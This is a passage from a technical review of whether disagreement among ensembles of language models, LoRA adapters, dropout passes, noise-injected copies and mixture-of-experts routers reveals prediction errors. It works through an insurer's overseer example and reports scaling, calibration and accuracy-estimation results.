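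| DataDecide, trained on C4 web text | 3 copies | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 31% |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma mixture | 3 copies | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 30% |
| Delphi | 3 copies | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | pairs | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.118 | 24% |
| Character-level models | 2 or 3 copies | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.082 | 17% |

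The exponents are rough and depend on which models are included. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded Pythia copies with unusually high loss, and including them raises the Pythia exponent from 0.138 to 0.169. They also excluded the two smallest sizes of DataDecide models trained on C4, where the slope changes, and including them lowers the exponent from 0.162 to 0.128. The models in each Qwen pair also differ in training data and recipe, so their figure does not describe independent copies of one model. The largest pair, two versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters each, shares its early training. The evidence for truly independent copies only goes up to about 10 billion parameters.

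More training data hardly changed the spread among character-level models once training had passed 25 bytes of text per parameter. If disagreement measured what a model could still learn from more of the same data, one would expect it to keep shrinking. Giving public models longer context also made little difference beyond a few dozen tokens. The remaining disagreement was concentrated on tokens that were hard to predict. Among Pythia models, the spread fell quickly with model size on easy tokens but slowly on hard ones.

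### How much of the error is visible

Disagreement appears to reveal a growing share of the error in larger models because the invisible loss fell faster than the spread in all six families, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. But calculating the visible share requires an estimate of the irreducible loss E, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the loss of the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, since no model can do better than E on average.

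The Delphi measurements show how much depends on this estimate. Between the smallest and the largest model, average loss fell from 0.665 to 0.446 nats per byte, and the spread (adjusted for the small number of members) fell from 0.0309 to 0.0162. Dividing the spread by the loss above E gives these visible shares:

| Assumed E (nats per byte) | Visible share at 447 million parameters | Visible share at 9.7 billion |
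|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

If E is set to zero, the visible share shrinks with model size instead of growing. Zero is unrealistic because text is not perfectly predictable, and the trend reverses only when E is below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the public family. The direction of the trend therefore looks fairly reliable, but its steepness does not. A second method avoids E by using a stronger model's predictions in place of the truth. It also gave a visible share that generally rose with size, though the level depended on which stronger model was used.

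Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the central estimates of the share of error that shows up as disagreement between two models range from 13% to 33%. An overseer who relied on that disagreement would still miss most of the models' error in predicting the next token.

### Copies that share part of their training

A cheaper way to build an ensemble is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and let the copies continue on the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their character-level models, branching at four points between 0.5% and 62.5% of the full training run. They compared each branched pair with a pair that had shared nothing. The share of the spread lost followed

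share lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the fraction of training completed before the split. If the copies share half their training, the loss is 0.857 × 0.5^0.445, or about 63% of the spread. If they share nine tenths, it is about 82%. Sharing half the training saves only a quarter of the cost of training a pair, because each member must still complete its own second half.

The nine-tenths figure lies beyond the latest branch they tested, and the formula must eventually fail because two copies that share all their training are identical and have no spread. They also used only one parent model and one independent comparison at each size. On a separate text sample, copies that split at 62.5% kept 25% to 38% of the independent spread, and the largest model kept the most. Larger models may therefore lose less spread to late branching than the formula implies.

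Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also froze the same parent models at the 62.5% point and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining text. The adapter pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of fully trained branches from the same point, or roughly 9% to 18% of the spread between independent models. Making the adapters larger did not close the gap. The adapters used different optimiser settings from the full branches, so their small size may not be the only cause. They also continued ordinary pretraining, whereas most adapter ensembles are trained for a particular task and can still improve calibration there.

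The experiment that pushed members apart during training, mentioned earlier, also used late-branched pairs, at four model sizes, and rewarded one member of each pair for disagreeing with the other. The spread rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the increase in the members' average loss offset 93% to 106% of the added spread. Here are the results for a model with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte:

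| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Loss after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary late branch | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Late branch rewarded for disagreeing | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent copies | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The independent copies disagreed more than the rewarded pair, yet individually they were no worse than the ordinary late branches.

Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles, encouraging or discouraging disagreement to varying degrees. Encouraging disagreement helped ensembles of very small networks and harmed ensembles of large ones. They attribute the harm to the effect on confident, correct predictions, which make up most of a large network's output. Adding disagreement to these predictions would not help an overseer either,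 because it would send more correct answers for review.

### Unfamiliar text and the size of the error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread outside ordinary prose, on chess games, folk tunes in musical notation, chemical formulas written as strings of letters, and computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean. The spread was higher than on web text, in some cases several times higher, and it still fell with model size. An overseer would hope for a higher spread on unfamiliar material, but some of this material may have been in the training data, and the members may simply have been less certain individually. The overseer also cannot tell from averages whether the spread is higher on the passages a model handles badly.

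Another of their experiments looked at individual predictions. A stronger model again stood in for the truth, and they tried to predict the average distance between the members' predictions and the stronger model's at a given point in the text. They compared three predictors: the spread, the entropy of a single member's prediction, and a linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activations. The table gives R² for the largest models tested in each public family. An R² of 1 would be perfect, and a negative R² is worse than always guessing the average.

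| Family | Spread | Single-model entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen pairs | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Spread performed best in all four families, although entropy did better at every size of the character-level models. Entropy is at a disadvantage because it also rises when the text is truly unpredictable. Spread has a built-in advantage because it is part of the target. The members' average distance from the stronger model equals the spread plus the pool's distance from that model. The probe was trained on only 1,152 examples, and more might have helped.

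Even with a perfect prediction of this distance, the insurer would not know whether a reply is correct. Two models might disagree about whether to open a reply with "Yes" or "Certainly", which produces spread at the first token but doesn't affect the customer. Both might then confidently write that claims are due within 60 days when the policy allows 30. The next-token loss averages over every word, but only a few words determine whether the answer is right. These experiments also tested base models on existing text rather than assistants answering questions.

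### Estimating the error rate of a whole dataset

Agreement between models does help researchers assess accuracy across a whole dataset. Earlier researchers had plotted many classifiers' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data and found that the points often fell close to a straight line. Finding that line requires correct labels for the shifted data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to do without those labels. They tested hundreds of separately trained image classifiers on more than 20 distribution shifts and measured how often each pair chose the same label. When accuracy followed a line, agreement usually followed almost the same line.

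On satellite photographs from different times and places, for example, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Both lines fit the points very closely, with R² above 0.99. The lines are straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each percentage with the corresponding point on a normal curve, stretching the scale near 0% and 100%.

Suppose the insurer has several models and measures how often each pair agrees on routine questions and on the new questions about business interruption. After the transformation, the pairs fall on a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5. A pair that agrees on 90% of routine questions (1.28 on the transformed scale) agrees on 78% of the new ones (0.78). If one of these models gets 80% of routine questions right (0.84), the insurer can use the same line to predict that it will get 63% of the new ones right (0.34), without checking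 any answers to the new questions.

Baek and colleagues tested a refined version of this method, which needs at least three models. On the eight shifts where the line held, its average error in estimating accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On the satellite photographs the error was 1.3 points, against 9.0 for simply treating the agreement rate as the accuracy. The best method based on confidence had an error of 1.5 points there and did slightly better on two of the other shifts. Checkpoints saved during a single training run could replace independently trained models, giving estimates within 2.2 points on one dataset and 3.6 on another.

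Ensembles of language models require more care in how their members differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT, two older language models, 450 times in all. Some copies began with a different random output layer, others saw the training data in a different order, and others trained on different tenths of the data. For models trained on questions about Wikipedia, the shifted tests included questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. The table gives the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score.

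| How the copies differed | Amazon questions | Reddit questions | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random output layer | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of training data | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of training data | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Copies that differed only in their data agreed too much on the shifted questions, so the method missed part of the drop in accuracy. This is the shared-error problem affecting an estimate for a whole dataset. Models fine-tuned from different starting points, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also fell on a common line. An ensemble that combined different models with random output layers had errors of 3.6% on both the Amazon and the Reddit questions, compared with 7.3% and 9.2% for the best confidence-based method.

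When accuracy stops following a line, agreement does too, which is a sign that the method may fail. On images of tumour tissue from different hospitals, Baek and colleagues found almost no linear relationship for either accuracy or agreement, and the estimates were off by 5.5 points. In the later study, the estimates for one set of blurred photographs were off by 66%, even though agreement still had an R² of 0.93. A confidence-based method was off by 25%. The study therefore treated the method as reliable only when R² was above 0.95.

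The method failed on models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, which is a more serious limitation for the insurer because many assistants work in roughly this way, from instructions alone. Without fine-tuning, checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B showed no clear linear trend in either accuracy or agreement on question answering. The study also did not test long written answers.

Where the method works, it helps people decide whether to use a model for a given kind of question, rather than which replies to check. In the example above, an estimated accuracy of 63% might persuade the insurer to stop using the model for business interruption. But the model gets 37 of every 100 new questions wrong, and the two models disagree on only 22. Even if the model is wrong every time they disagree, checking every disagreement would miss at least 15 of its errors, because the other model gave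 the same answer.

### Whether one larger model would do as well

Money spent on several models could instead pay for a single larger one. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued that the larger model can provide the same benefits, including better uncertainty estimates on shifted data. Their ensembles of image classifiers did disagree more on shifted images, but this was because more of those images left each member uncertain on its own. When they compared familiar and shifted images on which individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same. It is not yet known whether the higher spread on chess and chemistry would persist under the same comparison.

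Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one network four times as wide, which performed about equally well. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. The researchers concluded that disagreement indicates where a bigger model would do better. Ensembles were also no more robust than expected, since their accuracy on shifted data matched what one would expect from a single model with the same accuracy on familiar data. This held for ensembles that mixed architectures or used Monte Carlo dropout too.

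Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied simplified networks that train only the last layer and have more adjustable weights than training examples. They proved that an infinitely large ensemble of such networks makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The variance among the members therefore measures how far a typical member's predictions are from the wide network's, and in general it does not correspond to any standard notion of uncertainty.

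Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect that for large language models, pooling will eventually help more than using a larger model, because the spread falls more slowly than the rest of the loss. At the sizes they measured, most ensembles still did worse on ordinary text than a single model with the same compute budget. In one close comparison, a pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each beat a model twice that size trained on the same data, but only tied with a 598-million-parameter model that had used the same computation to train on more data. Many ensembles did better than the single model on the specialised texts.

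Their predictions of when ensembles will overtake single models on ordinary text are too imprecise for planning. For pairs of DataDecide models with a fixed amount of computation, the predicted crossover is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member. For Pythia pairs with a fixed amount of data, it is above 2.9 trillion. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a stronger reason to expect ensembles to outperform single models when data is limited. With a fixed body of text and no limit on computation, ensembles of independently trained language models approached a lower loss than a single model could reach at any size, even one carefully tuned to prevent overfitting.

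These comparisons are mainly about predictive performance, but an overseer may value disagreement even when the larger model predicts better. If Abe and colleagues are right about what disagreement indicates, a larger model is most likely to improve the replies on which small models disagree, so the insurer could send only those to a more expensive model. Disagreement is less likely to reveal errors that the larger model would also make.

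## Fine-tuning experiments with adapters and dropout

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as an insurer's past customer questions with approved replies. It takes little enough computing that researchers can run controlled experiments, changing how they create the ensemble members while keeping the pretrained model and the data the same.

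### Making members from one pretrained model

LoRA freezes the pretrained weights W₀ and adds a correction to some of the weight matrices. The correction is the product BA of two thin matrices, which contain far fewer numbers than the original. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable weights instead of 16.8 million. Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so every member starts out identical to the pretrained model. The members then diverge because each has a different random A and sees the training examples in a different order. To answer a question x, the ensemble averages the probabilities that its M members give to each possible answer y:

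p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x; W₀ + B_m A_m).

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used ensembles of adapters with LLaMA-13b. The model takes up 25 GB and each adapter 30 MB, so an ensemble of five needs about 25.15 GB instead of the 125 GB needed for five full copies. The ensemble still needs five passes to answer a question. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) also uses five rank-8 adapters with different seeds, while *Soft Specialists* (2026) trains its adapters together so that they influence one another.

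Other methods train one adapter and draw ensemble members from a probability distribution around its weights. Laplace-LoRA (Yang and colleagues, 2023) fits a Gaussian after training, making it wide in the directions where moving the weights hardly changes the loss. SWAG-LoRA fits a Gaussian to weights saved at intervals during training. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each number in A during training, without randomising B. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces DALorRA, which randomises much less. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight simple components, and DALorRA learns the probability of switching each one on. This adds 520 trainable numbers to an adapter that already has about 4.5 million.

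Compared with an ensemble, sampling from a distribution saves training time but not much running time. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that an ensemble takes three times as long to train as one adapter, while its own distribution-based method takes 1.23 times as long. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one adapter answered a set of questions in 51 seconds, while ten draws took 521 seconds with BLoB and 347 with DALorRA.

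Monte Carlo dropout also needs only one adapter. Wang and colleagues apply dropout to the adapter's inputs during training and at test time. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes how researchers use much the same methods to build ensembles of reward models, which score another model's outputs.

### Results on familiar questions

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five adapters on each of six multiple-choice question sets. Here are the ensemble's results on new questions from the same sets, with log loss in nats.

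| Question set | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 0.19 | 1.46 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 60% | 0.28 | 2.72 |
| MMLU science and technology | 411 | 41% | 0.40 | 4.04 |

On most of these sets the ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter, and adding members up to 20 helped by smaller and smaller amounts. But the ensemble was still very overconfident on some sets, as the last column shows. Assigning 25% to each of four options gives a log loss of 1.39. The ensemble's loss was higher than that on the last three sets, although it chose the right option far more often than chance, so it must have given some right answers almost no probability. A strong penalty on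 large weights in B prevented these extreme losses, and combining the penalty with the ensemble gave the lowest loss. Both MMLU sets had only about 400 training questions, which the adapters saw 20 times each.

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, found a similar dependence on the amount of data. They trained five adapters for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA and on the same two parts of MMLU. On CommonsenseQA, the members began to overfit after a couple of passes through the data, and the ensemble's loss then rose much less than theirs. On the MMLU sets, the ensemble was not clearly better than its average member. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the small training sets, which the members overfitted before learning anything general. An insurer with a few hundred approved replies might therefore gain little from training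 five adapters on them.

Results for Mühlematter and colleagues' LoRA-Ensemble are more favourable. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), it keeps much of the accuracy and calibration benefit of a full deep ensemble while using a fraction of the computing resources. Matching a deep ensemble of fine-tuned copies is a weaker test than matching independently pretrained models, since the fine-tuned copies also share their pretraining.

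### Results on questions unlike the training set

To study distribution shift, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, then tested it on other question sets. They regard school science questions from ARC-Challenge as a small shift and college physics as a large one. Each table cell gives accuracy, ECE and log loss. The last three methods average over draws or members as described above, with ten draws for BLoB and DALorRA.

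| Method | OpenBookQA (familiar) | ARC-Challenge (small shift) | College physics (large shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 87.9% / 0.098 / 0.61 | 81.5% / 0.145 / 1.07 | 42.4% / 0.384 / 2.25 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.2% / 0.098 / 0.62 | 81.4% / 0.136 / 1.03 | 46.5% / 0.331 / 2.02 |
| Adapter ensemble | 87.4% / 0.082 / 0.45 | 79.6% / 0.114 / 0.72 | 44.4% / 0.268 / 1.50 |
| BLoB | 87.7% / 0.034 / 0.38 | 78.7% / 0.070 / 0.61 | 47.0% / 0.123 / 1.28 |
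| DALorRA | 88.2% / 0.031 / 0.36 | 81.6% / 0.062 / 0.54 | 47.2% / 0.155 / 1.25 |

The adapter ensemble improved calibration everywhere, with larger absolute gains as the shift grew. BLoB and DALorRA improved it much further, even though each takes all its draws from a single adapter. This suggests that the number of separately trained members is not the most important factor. The physics column covers only 102 questions, so small differences there mean little.

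The table leaves out Laplace-LoRA because its results are hard to interpret. With the older Llama-2-7B, Laplace-LoRA answered 85% of ARC-Easy questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.46, which is possible only if it was severely underconfident. With Llama-3.1-8B, its loss on the same set was about as high, yet the reported ECE was 0.05. Laplace-LoRA lowered ECE on most sets, but may have done so partly by overcorrecting.

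Wang and colleagues also took adapters trained on CommonsenseQA and tested them on MMLU questions. Training made the model forget some of what it needed for MMLU. The ensemble did not prevent this, but it did improve the loss and calibration. They also tried to use the ensemble's confidence to tell familiar questions from shifted ones, and in some of these tests the AUROC was around 0.5 or lower. They suspect that a model that has learned to answer a question cannot recognise it as unfamiliar. If so, this failure would be harmless to an overseer who is looking for errors.

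Balabanov and Linander ran the same kind of test with disagreement itself, measured as mutual information. After training on CommonsenseQA, the members disagreed more on MMLU questions than on familiar ones, though the two groups overlapped a good deal. After training on MMLU's science and technology questions, the AUROC fell below 0.5, because the adapters disagreed more about new questions from the subject they were trained on than about the other two sets. Presumably those questions were harder. An overseer who read high disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar topic would have mistaken the familiar questions for the unfamiliar ones.

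### Whether disagreement did the work

The difference between an ensemble's loss and the average loss of its members equals their disagreement, by the identity that splits loss into a visible and an invisible part. In the table above, averaging lowered the single adapter's loss by about 0.16 on OpenBookQA (from 0.61), 0.35 on ARC-Challenge (from 1.07) and 0.75 on physics (from 2.25). Exam questions have a settled right answer, so the irreducible loss should be close to zero, and the visible part is roughly a quarter of the loss on familiar questions and a third on shifted ones. These shares are approximate because they treat the single adapter as a typical member of the ensemble.

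Disagreement therefore rose with the shift, but a lower loss does not mean that disagreement singled out the wrong answers. Suppose the single adapter kept its answers but gave each one the same fixed confidence, with the remaining probability split evenly over the other three options. The accuracies in the table are enough to calculate the resulting loss.

| Log loss | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | College physics |
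|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter as trained | 0.61 | 1.07 | 2.25 |
| Adapter ensemble | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Single adapter, every answer at 87.9% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.91 |
| Single adapter, every answer at its accuracy on that set | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.31 |

The adapter is 87.9% accurate on familiar questions, which an overseer could know in advance. Assigning that confidence to every answer does about as well as the ensemble on ARC-Challenge, although a constant cannot rank answers. On physics the ensemble does clearly better than this constant, so its confidence fell when it should have, but not far enough, since a constant set to the true accuracy on physics would have done better still. BLoB and DALorRA, at 1.28 and 1.25, only match a constant set to their own accuracy (1.27). They beat a constant on ARC-Challenge, which is better evidence that their probabilities distinguish one question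 from another.

Zhang and colleagues report another result that counts against disagreement as the main cause. They ran DALorRA once with each component scaled by its probability of being on, instead of drawing ten sets of switches. This version has no members to disagree, yet its uncertainty estimates remained competitive. Much of the improvement must therefore come from training with random switches, which stops the adapter from becoming so confident.

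There is less evidence about disagreement on individual answers. Balabanov and Linander plotted mutual information against the entropy of the averaged prediction, separately for right and wrong answers. For adapters trained on CommonsenseQA and tested on science and technology questions, many wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information when validation loss was lowest. The members were each unsure but agreed, like the two that both gave 0.5 in the cellar example, so sorting by disagreement would have missed these errors. With further training, mutual information rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Disagreement became more informative as the members became worse calibrated, which makes it awkward to rely on, because tuning the adapters well will weaken it.

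### Dropout in models that never trained with it

The original argument for Monte Carlo dropout assumes that the network was trained with dropout. Such a network learns to work with missing units, so each random pattern of missing units gives a network that fits the data reasonably well, and differences between passes can serve as a proxy for uncertainty about the weights. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, point out that many popular language models do not include dropout and conclude that this argument does not apply to them.

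Dropout can still be switched on in a model that shipped with it disabled. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) puts every dropout layer into training mode, sets the dropout rate in the attention layers to 0.1, measures the disagreement between passes, and then restores the original settings. This ensures that the passes differ. If the model never trained with dropout, however, the differences show how easily this kind of damage changes the output. An answer that changes easily may well be wrong, but this has to be tested, because it no longer follows from the theory. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) treats restored dropout as a random disturbance and varies whether it affects the attention or the feed-forward parts of 19 models.

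The size of the disagreement also depends on the dropout rate, which the experimenter chooses. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) ran a language model 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.1 and computed the BALD score for each token. It then confirmed that the score rises with the dropout rate, and takes this as a sign that the score behaves properly, since more noise in the weights should mean more epistemic uncertainty. But changing the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 does not change what the model has learned. Only comparisons between inputs at the same setting can be meaningful, as in Young's linear example, where the programmer's choice of starting values fixed the disagreement.

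*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared dropout with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, two methods with a firmer basis in probability theory. Those methods became more uncertain in gaps within the training data and beyond its range, but dropout often did not. The study did not test language models, but dropout failed on inputs where an overseer would want a warning.

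The adapter can be trained with dropout, which avoids introducing a disturbance it wasn't trained for, but the benefit is small. Wang and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over a single model and a far larger one from five separate adapters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, dropout left the ECE on OpenBookQA unchanged and reduced it on physics from 0.384 to 0.331, less than half the ensemble's reduction. One likely reason is that this kind of dropout disturbs only the adapter's small correction, not the 8 billion frozen weights.

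### Adding noise to a generative model

Liu and colleagues disturb the model in a different way, and theirs is the most direct test of a single-model ensemble on written answers. For each sampled reply, they add random numbers between zero and a small maximum to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers. They keep the same numbers for the whole reply, so each reply comes from one slightly altered model. The method needs no training, and a batch of replies can run in parallel, each with its own noise. The team drew ten replies per question and used the entropy of the final-answer counts to predict whether the most common answer was wrong.

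To isolate the effect of the noise, they first removed the randomness from word choice by always taking the most probable token. Any difference between replies then came from differences between the altered models, which is disagreement in the strict sense. With Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replies varied more when the majority answer was wrong. This variation had a correlation of 0.58 with the variation from ordinary sampling, so the two measures partly overlapped.

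They then combined noise with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.5 (a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common). The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers without and with noise.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
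| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise helped in nearly all settings, and it did not reduce accuracy in the GSM8K case study. The average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K, 0.020 on CommonsenseQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mathematics problems benefit most because the effect of the noise accumulates as the model works through several steps. The insurer's questions are probably more like TriviaQA, since most of them depend on whether the model has the right fact about a policy.

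Because a temperature of 0.5 is fairly low, Liu and colleagues used GSM8K to test whether more randomness of any kind might have helped. Without noise, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 brought no further improvement, whereas adding noise at 0.8 did. This is reasonable evidence that sampling from altered models provides information that resampling one model does not. However, they chose the amount of noise for each setting using questions with known answers, so a user would need some checked replies before starting. The altered models are also all close variants of one original, so they probably share its firmly learned errors.

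### Stopping early, and other cheap ways to lower confidence

Much of the overconfidence in these experiments comes from the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that the pretrained model, given three worked examples in its prompt, was well calibrated but often wrong. Fine-tuning made it more accurate but much too confident in its wrong answers. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the later stages of fine-tuning can worsen calibration while adding little accuracy. When Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on SciQ, a set of science questions, its accuracy rose from 93.0% at an early step to 93.4% later, while ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. With Qwen3-8B, the gain in accuracy was larger, from 95.3% to 96.7%, and ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.031.

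Stopping fine-tuning earlier is therefore the remedy that needs the least compute, since it shortens training and requires only one forward pass per question. It can also reduce the benefit of ensembling, because adapters that have barely moved from the pretrained model have had little chance to diverge from one another. Wang and colleagues found that strong early stopping could eliminate the ensemble's advantage, as could a penalty that kept the members' predictions close to those of the pretrained model.

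Xie and colleagues try to combine the accuracy of long training with the calibration of short training. Their method, early-uncertainty anchoring, saves a copy of the model from an early stage and continues training with two extra penalties. The first grows as the current predictions move away from the early copy's predictions. The second averages the early copy's internal features for each answer class, converts a question's distance from each average into probabilities, and pulls the current predictions towards those probabilities. For the language models, the early copy was either the pretrained model or the model after 5 to 15 training steps.

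They trained Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and tested it on that dataset and three others. The comparison methods included distillation, which trains one model to imitate an ensemble, in this case two teacher models. Each table cell shows expected calibration error (ECE), with accuracy in brackets.

| Method | ARC-Easy (familiar) | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.065 (92.8%) | 0.183 (79.8%) | 0.067 (92.4%) | 0.254 (72.1%) |
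| Imitating two teachers | 0.038 (93.0%) | 0.166 (77.9%) | 0.052 (92.0%) | 0.218 (72.7%) |
| Early-uncertainty anchoring | 0.017 (92.7%) | 0.093 (77.6%) | 0.025 (92.2%) | 0.125 (73.1%) |

Anchoring cut calibration error by roughly half or more on all three unfamiliar sets, using a single model and no disagreement signal. It lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about two points. The choice of early copy mattered a great deal. In the ARC-Challenge training runs, anchoring to a later, more accurate copy gave an ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.036 for the early one. The first penalty closely resembles one that Wang and colleagues tried in 2023 to keep predictions near the pretrained model's, so part of the benefit was available well before the method was named.

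Temperature scaling takes even less compute, because it adjusts a finished model with one number. Wang and colleagues, Balabanov and Linander, and Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their adapter experiments, and Xie and colleagues describe it without testing it on their language models. This is a serious gap, since most of the improvements above are in ECE and log loss, which a well-chosen temperature can also reduce. Ovadia and colleagues found with images that a temperature fitted on familiar data was wrong after a shift. That is a good reason to expect ensembles to do better under a large shift, but confirming this requires testing both methods on the same adapters.

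An ensemble could be more selective than any of these methods, lowering confidence mainly on questions where its members disagree. Suppose one adapter gives "yes, the cellar is covered" a probability of 99%. Four more are added, of which three also give 99% and one gives 1%, so the average is 79%. Scaling the first adapter with a temperature of 3.4 would also turn 99% into 79%, but it would do so on every question where that adapter gives 99%, including those where all five agree. If a reviewer checks the least confident replies first, temperature scaling never changes the order on yes/no questions and changes it only a little when there are more options, whereas an ensemble can change it substantially. Justifying the extra passes would therefore require showing that the ensemble ranks errors better, by AUROC or a risk-coverage curve, than one temperature-scaled adapter and one that stopped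 early. The main comparisons of adapter ensembles report accuracy, ECE and loss instead.

### From multiple choice to written replies

Nearly all the adapter results come from multiple-choice questions, where the model produces a single letter and averaging is simple. With written answers, the overseer has to compare whole replies, as Zhang and colleagues did for TriviaQA. They generated answers from several draws of the adapter and used the share of exactly matching answers as the confidence score. The AUROC was 0.821 for DALorRA, 0.819 for BLoB and 0.784 for the weakest of the four methods. All four draw from a distribution over adapters, so the comparison does not show whether any of them beats asking one ordinary adapter the same question ten times, which would take the same number of passes. Exact matching is also limited to short answers, such as the name of a river, and would not work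 for a paragraph about policy terms.

The models in these adapter and noise experiments have between 2 billion and 13 billion parameters, and most of the training sets have fewer than 10,000 questions. When Zhang and colleagues merged related question sets into a larger one, calibration generally improved for all methods. A commercial assistant is trained for much longer after pretraining, often with rewards for replies that people prefer, and its overconfidence may have causes other than training 20 times on the same 400 questions. If an adapter ensemble were trained on top of such an assistant, its members would differ only in the last and smallest part of their training.

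## Signals from mixture-of-experts models

Adapters, dropout and added noise create differences inside a model that would otherwise give one answer. A mixture-of-experts model seems not to need them, because each of its layers already contains dozens of sub-networks, called experts, and several of them process every token. Such models are also common. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that all 18 openly available models in the top 50 on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' preferences, were mixtures of experts. If the experts formed an ensemble, an overseer could measure their disagreement in a single pass without training anything.

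### How the router chooses experts

In most language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that one network with N smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, sets out the standard procedure for a token whose internal state is the vector u:

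1. The router multiplies u by a matrix of learned weights, which gives each expert i a score l_i.
2. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j).
3. The router picks the k experts with the highest probabilities. The others do no work on this token.
4. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, y = Σ_i g_i E_i(u), where g_i is p_i rescaled so that the k weights sum to one. Some models skip the rescaling.

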